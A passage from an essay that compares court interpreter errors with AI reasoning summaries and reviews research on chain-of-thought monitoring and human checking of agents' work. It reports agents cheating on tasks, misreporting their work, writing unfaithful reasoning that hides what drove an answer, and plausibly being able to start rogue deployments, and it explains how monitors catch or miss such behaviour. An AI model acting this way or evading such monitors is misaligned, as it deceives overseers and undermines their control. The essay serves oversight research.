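In *People v. Sokau* (2015), a California Court of Appeal case, Richard Sokau was accused of hitting a man with one beer bottle and throwing another at him. Sokau appeared to speak fluent English, but on the first day of trial he said he would feel more comfortable with an interpreter in Palauan, a Pacific island language. The interpreter kept saying "he" when Sokau must have said "I", so it was often unclear which man Sokau was talking about. The trial judge suspected that Sokau and the interpreter were having a conversation and that the interpreter was then "relaying in general terms" what Sokau had said.

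After the jury convicted him, Sokau claimed what the California Court of Appeal called "ineffective assistance of interpreter". Two of the three judges held that he had forfeited the claim. His lawyer had asked whether the interpreter could translate in the first person, but they regarded this as a suggestion rather than an objection, so there was no ruling for them to review. They added that the jury had understood his defence anyway, and that his story of a fall onto concrete could not explain the glass in the victim's face.

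The dissenting judge, Arthur Gilbert, counted 39 times when the interpreter disobeyed the order to use the first person and 15 times when the trial judge had to interrupt. The interpreter also confused "friend" with "girlfriend". Gilbert worried most about a phrase that reads well in English. Sokau supposedly said that the victim fell "in the parking lot", although both sides agreed that the fight took place in a nearby cul-de-sac. The prosecutor told jurors that Sokau's story made no sense. Gilbert suspected that the interpreter had not known how to translate "cul-de-sac", but he had only the English to go on, so this remained a guess.

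The New Mexico case concerned what the defendant could understand, not his own testimony. Wallace Sanchez, who was deaf and did not speak, was on trial for drunk driving. Two of his four interpreters put the proceedings into sign language, and the other two, who were deaf themselves, turned that into a form he could follow more easily. After the first prosecution witness, the interpreters told the judge that Sanchez was not understanding them and that this had been a problem for some time, and they refused to go on. The judge threatened to jail them for contempt, and Sanchez's lawyer then agreed to let his daughter interpret the rest.

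The New Mexico Court of Appeals upheld the conviction because it had "no factual basis" for finding that Sanchez had failed to understand. The interpreters had not been under oath, nobody had asked them for examples, and nobody had questioned Sanchez. His appeal described the daughter as sixteen and untrained, but the record contained no evidence of that. The court thought the trial judge should have done more to find out, and suggested that Sanchez bring a separate post-conviction case where he could present new evidence.

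Four people who knew both languages had reported a failure as it happened, but their reports still did not count as proof. A short hearing with a few questions to Sanchez about what the witness had said might have been enough. A video of the signing would have let another interpreter judge the interpretation, but the usual sound recording would have been useless because it does not capture signs.

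### Check interpreters and tapes

A check interpreter listens to the official interpreter and reports errors. *People v. Suarez* (2020), a California Supreme Court case in which the defence failed to get a check interpreter, gives a small example of how useful one can be.

Arturo Juarez Suarez stood trial for four murders and the rape of a woman who survived. At a preliminary hearing, the woman shouted a few phrases at him in Spanish. The interpreter who had been translating her testimony reported the words afterwards but was unsure how to translate "desgraciado". Juarez's own interpreter, who happened to be there, suggested "a horrible person", then added two things the first interpreter had left out, "I hate you" and "Why?"

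At trial, Juarez's lawyers asked for a check interpreter. The judge refused because Juarez had not shown that he needed one, but allowed him to tape the Spanish-speaking witnesses. On appeal, Juarez argued that his lawyers were "in no position" to know when translations were full and accurate. The California Supreme Court upheld the refusal. Under an earlier decision, a check interpreter may be a solution when a party shows that the official interpreter might be biased or lack skill, and Juarez had not shown this.

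This is close to circular, because a lawyer who speaks only English needs someone like a check interpreter to discover the official interpreter's mistakes. The permission to tape partly makes up for this, because the defence could pay a second interpreter to check doubtful passages in the evening and then raise any errors the next day. But the court cited nothing from those tapes in its ruling on interpreter errors. Juarez gave three examples of incorrect or clarified interpretations elsewhere in the record, and the court held that he had forfeited any claims about witness interpreters' errors that he was raising for the first time.

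A different tape in the same case did lead to a correction. Police had videotaped an interview with Juarez through an interpreter, and the defence sought a mistrial over errors in the interpreting and in the written transcript. The trial judge found one serious mistake in the transcript. Detectives had asked Juarez why he hadn't killed the woman and whether he had meant to come back and do it. The transcript gave his answer as "No. First I was going to take her to see the children." The judge told jurors that they might hear "No, well, first I was going to take the children" on the tape, and that this was "significantly different". The judge instructed them to treat the tape as the evidence and to listen carefully to that answer. The jury could consider the correct words before reaching a verdict because the defence had raised the error during the trial and the tape was available.

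An appeal can also fail even when a tape proves that the interpreter made an error. In a Minnesota case that Hovland describes, a Cuban immigrant named Mitjans had shot a man in a bar. According to the court's interpreter, Mitjans testified that he drew his gun to "coerce" another man. A defence interpreter who reviewed the trial tape said that Mitjans had meant to "caution" him. The court's interpreter also said that the victim tried to "tackle" Mitjans, but the defence interpreter thought Mitjans had described a man charging like a bull. In 1987 the Minnesota Supreme Court decided that these differences could not have affected the verdict. It reinstated his convictions, which a lower court had overturned partly because of the interpreting.

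Hovland thinks word choices like these could have made the difference between conviction and acquittal. That seems fair for "coerce", since a verb that suggests a threat hurts a man's claim of self-defence. The court had better grounds for discounting "tackle", because Mitjans had acted out the charge for the jury. Both sides could at least identify the disputed words, which Sokau and Tercero-Bautista could not do.

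The same was true in *United States v. Gomez*, a 1990 federal drug case in which an interpreter translated "disco" as "the Elks Lodge", the place where the drug deal had allegedly happened. According to Miller, the Eleventh Circuit agreed that the error had caused some prejudice but did not consider the trial fundamentally unfair, and the conviction stood.

### Whether silence should forfeit the claim

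The majority in Sokau's case reasoned that requiring an objection lets the trial judge correct the error and prevents "gamesmanship by the defense". Miller quotes a 1989 federal ruling that made the second point more strongly. The court wrote that letting defendants keep quiet during the trial and complain about the translation only after a guilty verdict would be "an open invitation to abuse".

The first reason is strong. Juarez's lawyers got the interview transcript corrected because they spoke up. When they told the judge one morning that they had barely heard the surviving victim the day before, the victim got another microphone and Juarez got permission to listen to her directly in Spanish. Fixes like these take minutes. A retrial might come years later, after memories have faded, and would force a victim to testify again.

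Both reasons, however, assume that someone on the defence side noticed the error. A defendant can't save a mistake for appeal without knowing about it. Miller and Hovland both point out that defendants who need an interpreter are the people least able to notice an interpreter's mistakes. Even a bilingual lawyer can't be expected to cross-examine a witness and check the interpreter at the same time.

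It is more reasonable to suspect defendants of keeping quiet as a tactic when they understand both languages, but they may have other reasons. The defendant Her spoke English and did not press his lawyer to object because he was afraid of making a bad impression on the jury. Lee complained to his lawyer so often that the judge reprimanded him, through the lawyer, for trying to undermine the jury's confidence in the English version. The Minnesota Supreme Court later held that Lee, who had apparently worked as an interpreter, had every opportunity to point out mistakes as they arose.

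The forfeiture rule works best for errors that are noticeable in the English. Everyone at Sokau's trial could hear the interpreter say "he" for "I", and his lawyer could have asked for a replacement. The judge had already stepped in 15 times and may have learned little from a formal objection, but it would have forced a decision on whether to continue with that interpreter. The rule makes little sense for mistranslations that sound fluent in English, because the defence's silence is no evidence that it was deliberately withholding an objection.

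A fairer rule would start the deadline for objecting when a party could first have compared the two versions. The 1914 New Mexico ruling already leaves room for this, since it lets a party raise a mistranslation after the trial if they can prove it. In practice, proving it requires a recording and someone who knows both languages to listen to it. Hovland proposes that courts tape every bilingual proceeding and have the tapes reviewed for errors, and that prosecutors bear the burden of proving that the interpretation was accurate. Prosecutors would then have a reason to pay for a second interpreter.

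## Reasoning summaries shown in place of a model's full reasoning

A developer who pays to use a commercial AI model often holds a complete copy of the model's reasoning, but the copy is encrypted and only the company that runs the model has the key. The developer can read at most a summary and cannot hire someone independent to check it against the full reasoning, whereas a lawyer who has a tape of a hearing can hire a second interpreter to check the first.

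A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes before it answers or between its actions. It can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. A *reasoning summary* is a shortened or rewritten version that the AI company supplies in its place. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this. People who oversee agents built on these companies' models therefore have to rely on a summary to work out why an agent acted, if they get any account of its reasoning at all.

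### How a summary reaches the reader

Developers use these models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the company's servers. The model writes its chain of thought before its answer. At Anthropic, a different model summarizes the chain of thought as it comes in, and the developer receives the summary before the answer. Anthropic says in *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, that the summary preserves the key ideas, but customers can't check this. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so it can't correct mistakes in it.

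Omissions from a reasoning summary matter little for simple arithmetic, because anyone can check the steps shown. Anthropic's sample request is for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary includes the name of Euclid's method and the three divisions that lead to 21.

A sample from OpenAI is harder to interpret. Asked for the capital of France, the model answers only "The capital of France is Paris." The four-sentence summary of its reasoning includes the thought that it might be nice to add "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known, but the answer doesn't do this. The model may have had the idea and dropped it, or the summarizer may have made it up. Customers can't find out which, because OpenAI doesn't release the original reasoning.

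OpenAI's sample summary and one of Google's are written in the first person. Google's summary for a quadratic equation is headed "My Thought Process" and includes the line "My gut tells me to try factoring". Court interpreters also say "I" when they speak for a witness, but everyone in the courtroom can see that a second person is talking. Someone reading a summary has no such reminder and can easily take it for the reasoning itself. *Thinking*, Google's guide for its cloud customers, adds to the confusion by first describing a view of the "full thinking process" in Agent Studio, Google's workspace for trying out models, and later stating that the panel there shows a summary.

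Anthropic's newer models can also write short progress updates between tool calls, for whoever is watching the agent. One sample reads, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token." Each update is already the model's account of its work, and the developer receives only a summary of it. Under the setting that shows all summaries, nothing distinguishes summarized updates from summarized reasoning, so a reviewer can't tell which sentences came from text the model wrote for a reader and which came from its working notes.

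### What developers and users can see

The three companies' current documentation describes very similar arrangements.

| | OpenAI (GPT-6.2) | Anthropic (Claude 5.5 and Fable 5.2) | Google (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning in readable form | No | No | No |
| Summary through the API | On request; may require the customer to verify its organisation | On request | On request |
| Encrypted reasoning | Sent to developers when OpenAI does not store the conversation | Sent with each block of reasoning | Sent with each step of reasoning |
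| What the customer pays for | Full reasoning | Full reasoning | Full reasoning |

People who use a product built on one of these models see only what its developer passes on, and a developer who didn't request summaries has none to pass on. Even a requested summary can be empty if the model reasoned very little, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Anthropic returns some passages only in encrypted form for safety reasons.

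Anthropic now shows less of its models' reasoning than it used to. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, models returned the summary by default, and its first few lines were more detailed than the rest. Current models return an empty field by default. Asking a model to write out its reasoning in the answer may also fail, because Anthropic's newest models can refuse the request as "reasoning extraction".

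Outsiders have had trouble keeping track of when a model's full reasoning is available. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, listed a setting that returned the full text, based on Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026. Anthropic now states that no display setting does so. An organisation that chose a model because it could inspect the reasoning might lose that ability in the next version.

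### Encrypted reasoning

Companies send developers the model's reasoning in encrypted form, which developers can't read, because the model needs it later. After each tool call, the developer's software sends the encrypted reasoning back with the tool's result, the company's server decrypts it, and the model continues from its earlier reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures* says developers must return the encrypted reasoning.

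The encrypted copy does well on every property that makes a source record auditable except access for reviewers. At Anthropic it holds the full reasoning. The developer can keep it for as long as they like, it arrives attached to the step it belongs to, and the company's servers can detect alterations. McCanna describes the access problem in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*. The saved logs of Anthropic's coding agent, which McCanna opened to read its reasoning, contained a 600-character signature and no text. McCanna wrote that getting the full text requires an enterprise agreement with Anthropic.

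The copy is also a fragile record, because it is useful only while the company keeps the key. Even within a conversation, OpenAI removes the model's earlier reasoning if the customer switches to another model family or a less capable model. From GPT-6.2 on, it also does so if someone edits the earlier messages. Anthropic's newest models produce blocks that work only in the account that created them or one linked to it.

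Developers can't check encrypted reasoning blocks for secrets because they can't read them. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) exploited a security flaw to read encrypted reasoning in logs that developers had posted publicly. They found 182 credentials, including passwords and access keys.

### Why companies withhold the full text

One reason developers show summaries instead of full reasoning is competition. In *distillation*, a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one, and step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for this. OpenAI describes its rules for removing reasoning as safeguards against distillation. It has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council.

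Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason but does not explain further on that page. One plausible danger is that the reasoning contains information that the answer withholds. Panfilov and colleagues found hazardous information in the hidden reasoning of models that had refused a harmful request in their visible answers.

A third reason to withhold the full reasoning is that publishing it could weaken oversight. Some of it would embarrass companies, and they would be tempted to train their models to write more presentable reasoning. Such training might remove the alarming sentences without removing the behaviour they revealed, so anyone monitoring the model would lose the warning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, advises its members in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* not to train reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. It also declines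 to recommend public disclosure, because that could put outside pressure on developers to "sanitize" what their models write.

Critics reply that people who rely on a model for legal, medical or software work need to see how it reached a conclusion. The Social Science Research Council post points out that DeepSeek published the full reasoning of its R1 model and that users liked being able to follow it. The post proposes graduated access rather than asking every company to do the same. Businesses that use AI in critical work would get the full reasoning, safety researchers would get enough of it to test their methods, and regulators of high-risk systems would get auditable records.

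Another complaint is about billing. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that hidden reasoning in OpenAI's models was often more than ten times as long as the answer. Customers pay for all of it and can't verify its length. There is some evidence against overcharging. On 120 programming problems, the text that Panfilov and colleagues recovered was close to the length for which the companies billed. But they needed a security flaw to recover it, and customers should be able to check their bills without one.

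Graduated access would meet most of the companies' concerns. A safety researcher or regulator bound by confidentiality is unlikely to build a rival model from what they read, or to publish dangerous instructions. The worry about training is harder to dismiss, since a regulator who can fine a company gives it a motive to tidy up the model's reasoning. But that is a much weaker argument against decrypting one run after something has gone wrong than against constant inspection by people the company wants to please. The developer already has the encrypted copy, so the company would only have to decrypt it.

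### Outside evaluators

An evaluator with an ordinary account sees what any developer sees, and needs an agreement with the company to see more. The broadest example so far is the access that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including raw chains of thought, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI in their own work.

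METR examined whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But the companies could drop out at any point without an announcement, and they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that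 were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment.

METR is open about these limits, and it had far better access than the public. But for everyone else, its report is another account of reasoning they can't read. The public report from the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack has the same limitation, because it paraphrases the agents' reasoning.

### What a summary might leave out

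In the example of the deleted customer records, the agent's chain of thought included an untested assumption that a plain comparison of dates should work. A summarizer might reduce this to "Identified records older than 90 days and removed them." That is a fair summary of the plan, but it leaves out the assumption that caused the loss. The omission would be easy to make because nothing at that point suggested that the assumption was wrong.

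There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, since only the companies have both texts. In June 2025 the *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* post said that no tools existed to assess how faithful the summaries were. Panfilov and colleagues have since compared some summaries with the hidden reasoning they recovered, and found the reasoning more detailed. But they could not guarantee that the recovered text was word for word, and a longer text would be expected to have more detail anyway. An overseer would need to know how often the missing detail would have changed a decision.

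Models that publish their reasoning also allow a comparison between that reasoning and the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested such models on questions with misleading hints. Someone who read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. For two of the models, the figure was above 90%, although cut-off outputs accounted for a little of it in one of them. A purpose-written summary should do better, since an answer isn't meant to summarize the reasoning. But the result shows that much of what a reviewer would want to know can appear only in the reasoning.

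OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured the value of the full text on a larger scale. The researchers had one language model, the monitor, read material from another model and predict something about its behaviour. They built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, of three types:

- In intervention tests, they changed something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell why the behaviour had changed.
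- In process tests, they used problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and checked whether the monitor could tell which one the model had used.
- In outcome tests, they measured some property of the result independently, such as whether a coding agent had cheated on its task, and checked whether the monitor could predict it.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags every case scores zero. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. They also gained more from extra computing time. Results were generally good, but OpenAI found very low monitorability on a test of sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want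 to hear.

The researchers also tried asking the model follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The questions helped, but less so when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. An overseer who questions an agent about a suspicious report should expect the same problem.

OpenAI didn't test monitors that read summaries. Such monitors would probably do better than those that see no reasoning and worse than those that see all of it, but the results don't show where in that range they would fall. That may depend on the kind of problem. A summary would have to leave out a lot to hide an agent's elaborate plan to cheat, but it could easily omit a single remark about a date format.

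Secrecy also limited which other companies' models OpenAI could compare with its own in this research. It needed models whose full reasoning was available, so it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released before Anthropic switched to summaries, and two Chinese models.

### Whether the full chain of thought is itself a source

A summary of a model's reasoning has to match the chain of thought it was written from, just as an interpreter's English has to match the witness's original words. But an overseer usually wants to know what led the model to act, and the chain of thought may not fully show this, because a model can do some of its processing without writing it down.

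Anthropic's researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions that Claude had answered incorrectly. They added a clue that gave away the answer, and in one version the clue included a statement that Claude had gained unauthorised access to a system. When Claude then answered correctly, they assumed it had used the clue and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Often it did not, and researchers call such a chain of thought *unfaithful*.

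In 2025 METR repeated the test and got the same results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but drew a more hopeful conclusion. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR argues that the clues were too easy. If a clue gives the answer, the model can use it without writing out any reasoning, so there is no reason to expect the clue to appear in the text. Complicated plans, such as covert sabotage, would probably need written reasoning, which a monitor could read.

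To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and paired them with hard maths problems whose answers the models could not guess. To use one clue, an email exchange, the model had to solve the brainteaser in the first email and then add four. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. Only three plausibly had a chain of thought that neither showed the main steps nor mentioned a clue.

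That result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. METR gives an invented example in which the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then does the rest of the clue's calculation. This counts as faithful because the steps are there, even though the model gives a false source for them. An auditor could follow the arithmetic and still be misled about what prompted it.

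METR's second test matters more for oversight. METR gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model being tested had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on the easiest clues, which the chain of thought often didn't mention. A reader can notice that a solution appears abruptly even if the text doesn't explain where it came from. But among 10,000 runs that didn't use a clue, a detector with that record would wrongly flag about 380.

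METR's conditions were also somewhat artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not use many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used what it called a "rather unnatural prompt" to make the models rely on them. All the models it tested date from 2025.

Newer work gives more reason for caution. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that in 11.8% of cases, models did not acknowledge the hint in either their reasoning or their answer. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) studied a modified version of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Even when nobody told it to hide anything, monitors learned less from its reasoning than from the original model's on maths, coding and physics tasks. It seems to have completed extra tasks without mentioning them. The gap remained between chains of thought of similar length, so brevity alone doesn't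 explain it.

Raw reasoning can also be hard to follow. Panfilov and colleagues print a passage recovered from GPT-5 about an operating system fault. It keeps breaking off into fragments such as "Time soared" and "Focus on marinade". The recovery process may have garbled some of it. If the original looked anything like this, a summarizer would have had to guess at the meaning, and a fluent summary would have hidden how unclear the reasoning was. Even a clear chain of thought can be wrong about the facts, as when a model misread its own situation in one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

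A reviewer of an agent's work can check the chain of thought against the tool calls in the trace, which the surrounding software records. In the database example, the agent wrote that a plain comparison should work and then ran a command that made one. The two match, so the written reasoning is good evidence of how the mistake happened. If the agent had written that it would convert the dates first, the command would have contradicted it. If it had written nothing about dates, the command would still show which records it deleted and by what rule, but not whether the agent had considered the format.

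## Experiments on people checking work through AI summaries

An approver who can open an agent's full trace may still miss a mistake in it. Experiments on how people check AI work have mostly been small, but several suggest that making the work easier to follow can also make people more willing to accept it, even when it is wrong.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* provides the most detailed evidence on checking agents' work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent system they had helped to build. It can browse the web, run code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

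### Errors that people missed in a list of steps

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs and supervised all three at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, save a website's tuna appetizers to an alphabetized file, and work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. The researchers chose jobs on which the agent sometimes made mistakes, and didn't plant any errors themselves. The screen showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser.

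Among completed attempts, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium sums. The most common aquarium error, with six cases, was that the agent estimated the youth ticket price because it could not find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could have caught the error by checking the browser, but not by reading the log more carefully, because the agent had written that line itself.

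Nine participants found the display too long, repetitive or hard to understand. Four looked mainly at the final result, and four others looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. A message like "cleaned up stale records" would give such readers no reason to look further.

### Why a sensible plan is weak evidence

The second study tested shorter accounts. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, saw questions that the agent had finished answering and had to decide whether each answer was correct. The researchers had prepared three kinds of summary by hand:

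- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A "citation" summary explained the answer in prose, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made.

The full trace was always available beside the summary. Each participant judged three answers with each design, two of them wrong.

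Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Six participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent with a sensible plan can still misread a page, and the agent that deleted the customer records also had a sensible plan.

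Participants took longest with the specification, at about 525 seconds per answer against 390 for each of the other designs. They also found it detached from what the agent had done, and turned to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore have come from the trace. Some may also have come from easier questions, because each design had its own set.

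### Faster checking and false confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the specification and the trace on one screen, so that clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this screen and four with a copy of the ordinary display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web, had about five minutes per answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

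When participants caught a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new screen and 73% with the old, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen, and that the gain in accuracy came from two correct answers they had rejected when using the old one.

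Participants' confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8. One likely reason is that the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't, so a wrong answer could appear beside a column of green ticks. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

### What twelve participants can show

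Twelve people are enough to discover that a problem exists, but too few to measure how common it is. If one user in five makes a certain mistake, there is a 93% chance that at least one of twelve will make it. Catching 13 of 24 wrong answers is a rate of 54%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

Comparing two screens is harder still. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge this and report effect sizes (differences between two averages, in standard deviations) with 95% confidence intervals. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new screen might have moderately reduced accuracy or greatly improved it. The effect on the time taken to catch an error was −0.65, and its interval just includes zero.

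The effect on confidence in wrong answers was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. The estimate is based on only 11 judgments per screen, some of which probably came from the same people. The participants were technology workers who could redo a job themselves on the web, and many did, which may have hidden differences between the screens. The false confidence is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but 0.85 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

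Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) provide stronger evidence that showing an AI's reasoning makes people defer to it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, they paid 752 people for correct hiring decisions. Participants saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the second half, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which they knew the AI adviser didn't have. They made their own decision, read the AI's recommendation, and decided again.

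Participants who read the AI's reasoning made less use of the personality rating, which the AI didn't have. When they had the rating, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of final decisions, compared with 81.3% of those who saw a brief version and 81.7% of those who saw a long one. The rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without any reasoning, but by only 15.0 with the long version.

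Length made almost no difference to agreement. But even the long version was a model's tidied rewrite of the original reasoning, so this part of the experiment did not test the effect of access to the original.

### A summary against the full reasoning

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared summaries of a model's reasoning about exam questions with the full text, but they did not use an agent's trace. They showed 125 people with a high-school education eight answers each to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. DeepSeek's R1 model had written the answers, and half were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material with the answers. A second model wrote the summaries, which were meant to be under 250 words.

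| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People accepted about half of the wrong answers whether they read the summary or the full reasoning. Those who read the full reasoning accepted more of the correct answers, which explains their higher accuracy. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between the groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that either the summary or the full reasoning is better.

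The participants' ratings are another sign of false confidence. Participants rated the full reasoning helpful in 56.5% of cases. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

These participants mostly could not solve the problems and had nothing to check the reasoning against. An approver with an agent's trace is better placed to find errors, because tool outputs can contradict what the agent wrote. A closer test would be to plant errors in agents' work, then give some reviewers only a summary and others the same summary with a searchable trace.

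### How summaries change what they summarize

Readers need the source more when a summary is less accurate. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to find conclusions that were broader than the original, such as a finding about the adults in one trial that became a claim about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases.

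Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* reports that some of the chatbots tested were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralize as human summarizers. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the chance of an overgeneralization compared with asking for a simple summary, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*.

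Newer models in the test tended to do worse than older ones. The newest ones tested, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, so the result doesn't show how models from late 2026 would do.

An account of the database job with the same fault could hide the mistake by stating "The dates are written year first" when the agent had looked at only five records.

Summaries by people are not always safer than an AI's. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4's summaries of simulated patient records were less likely than clinicians' to leave out important information, though they scored lower, at 7.00 out of 10 against 7.39.

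Readers are worst at noticing errors of omission. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured how often people missed an error in a model's reasoning and still reported high trust in the model or agreement with it. This happened in 35% to 42% of cases when the error was an omission, and in 9% to 14% when it was a contradiction or an invented fact. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because they don't leave two conflicting statements in the text for a careful reader to compare.

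### Whether full traces overwhelm reviewers

People often object that nobody reads full records and that a long trace buries errors a good summary would reveal. Time is certainly a problem. Clinicians in the GPT-4 comparison took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read one simulated patient record, which is most of a ten-minute British GP appointment. Agent traces can be far longer, and even the professionals who investigated OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack faced this problem.

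Part of the difficulty comes from how software displays a trace. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people answer questions about two agent runs, one in a standard dashboard and one in an interface the researchers had built. Both offered the same categories of information. With the new interface, participants took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. A score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for some of the gap in accuracy. The questions also asked people to look things up, such as how the agent had spent its time, which is easier than finding an error nobody has mentioned.

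Better displays of a model's reasoning don't always help people make correct judgments. On easy questions in *ReTrace* (2025), people got 17 of 18 judgments right with the raw reasoning, 16 with one diagram of it, and 17 with another.

Raw traces can be useful even without a better display. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 software engineering students whether changes to an agent's reusable instructions had broken anything. The students accepted fewer harmful changes when they also had three raw traces than when they saw the change alone, and their median time fell from 95 seconds to 83. They did better still with automated tests built from past traces, taking a median of 61 seconds. The published error rates don't add up to 100%, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

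People's preferences are a poor guide to which display best helps them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in short pieces of reasoning and showed them to 50 people in six formats. Participants located 95.5% of the errors in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With a format that set out a plan first, they located 57.1% and raised more false alarms, yet more of them chose this format as their favourite than chose the step-by-step one. The texts averaged about four steps, so the study is weak evidence of how well people would find errors among thousands.

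Sun and colleagues tested eight AI models as monitors. Most were better at spotting decisions a user should check when the evidence was sorted and linked to its source than when they had the original context.

It therefore makes sense not to make people start with a long trace, but they should still be able to consult it. A reviewer can search the trace for a particular entry, and an organization that cannot read every trace can read a sample.

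### What a reviewer reads first and what they can open

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients. For some patients, the physicians had only the hospital record. For others, they also had an AI summary that listed the notes it came from.

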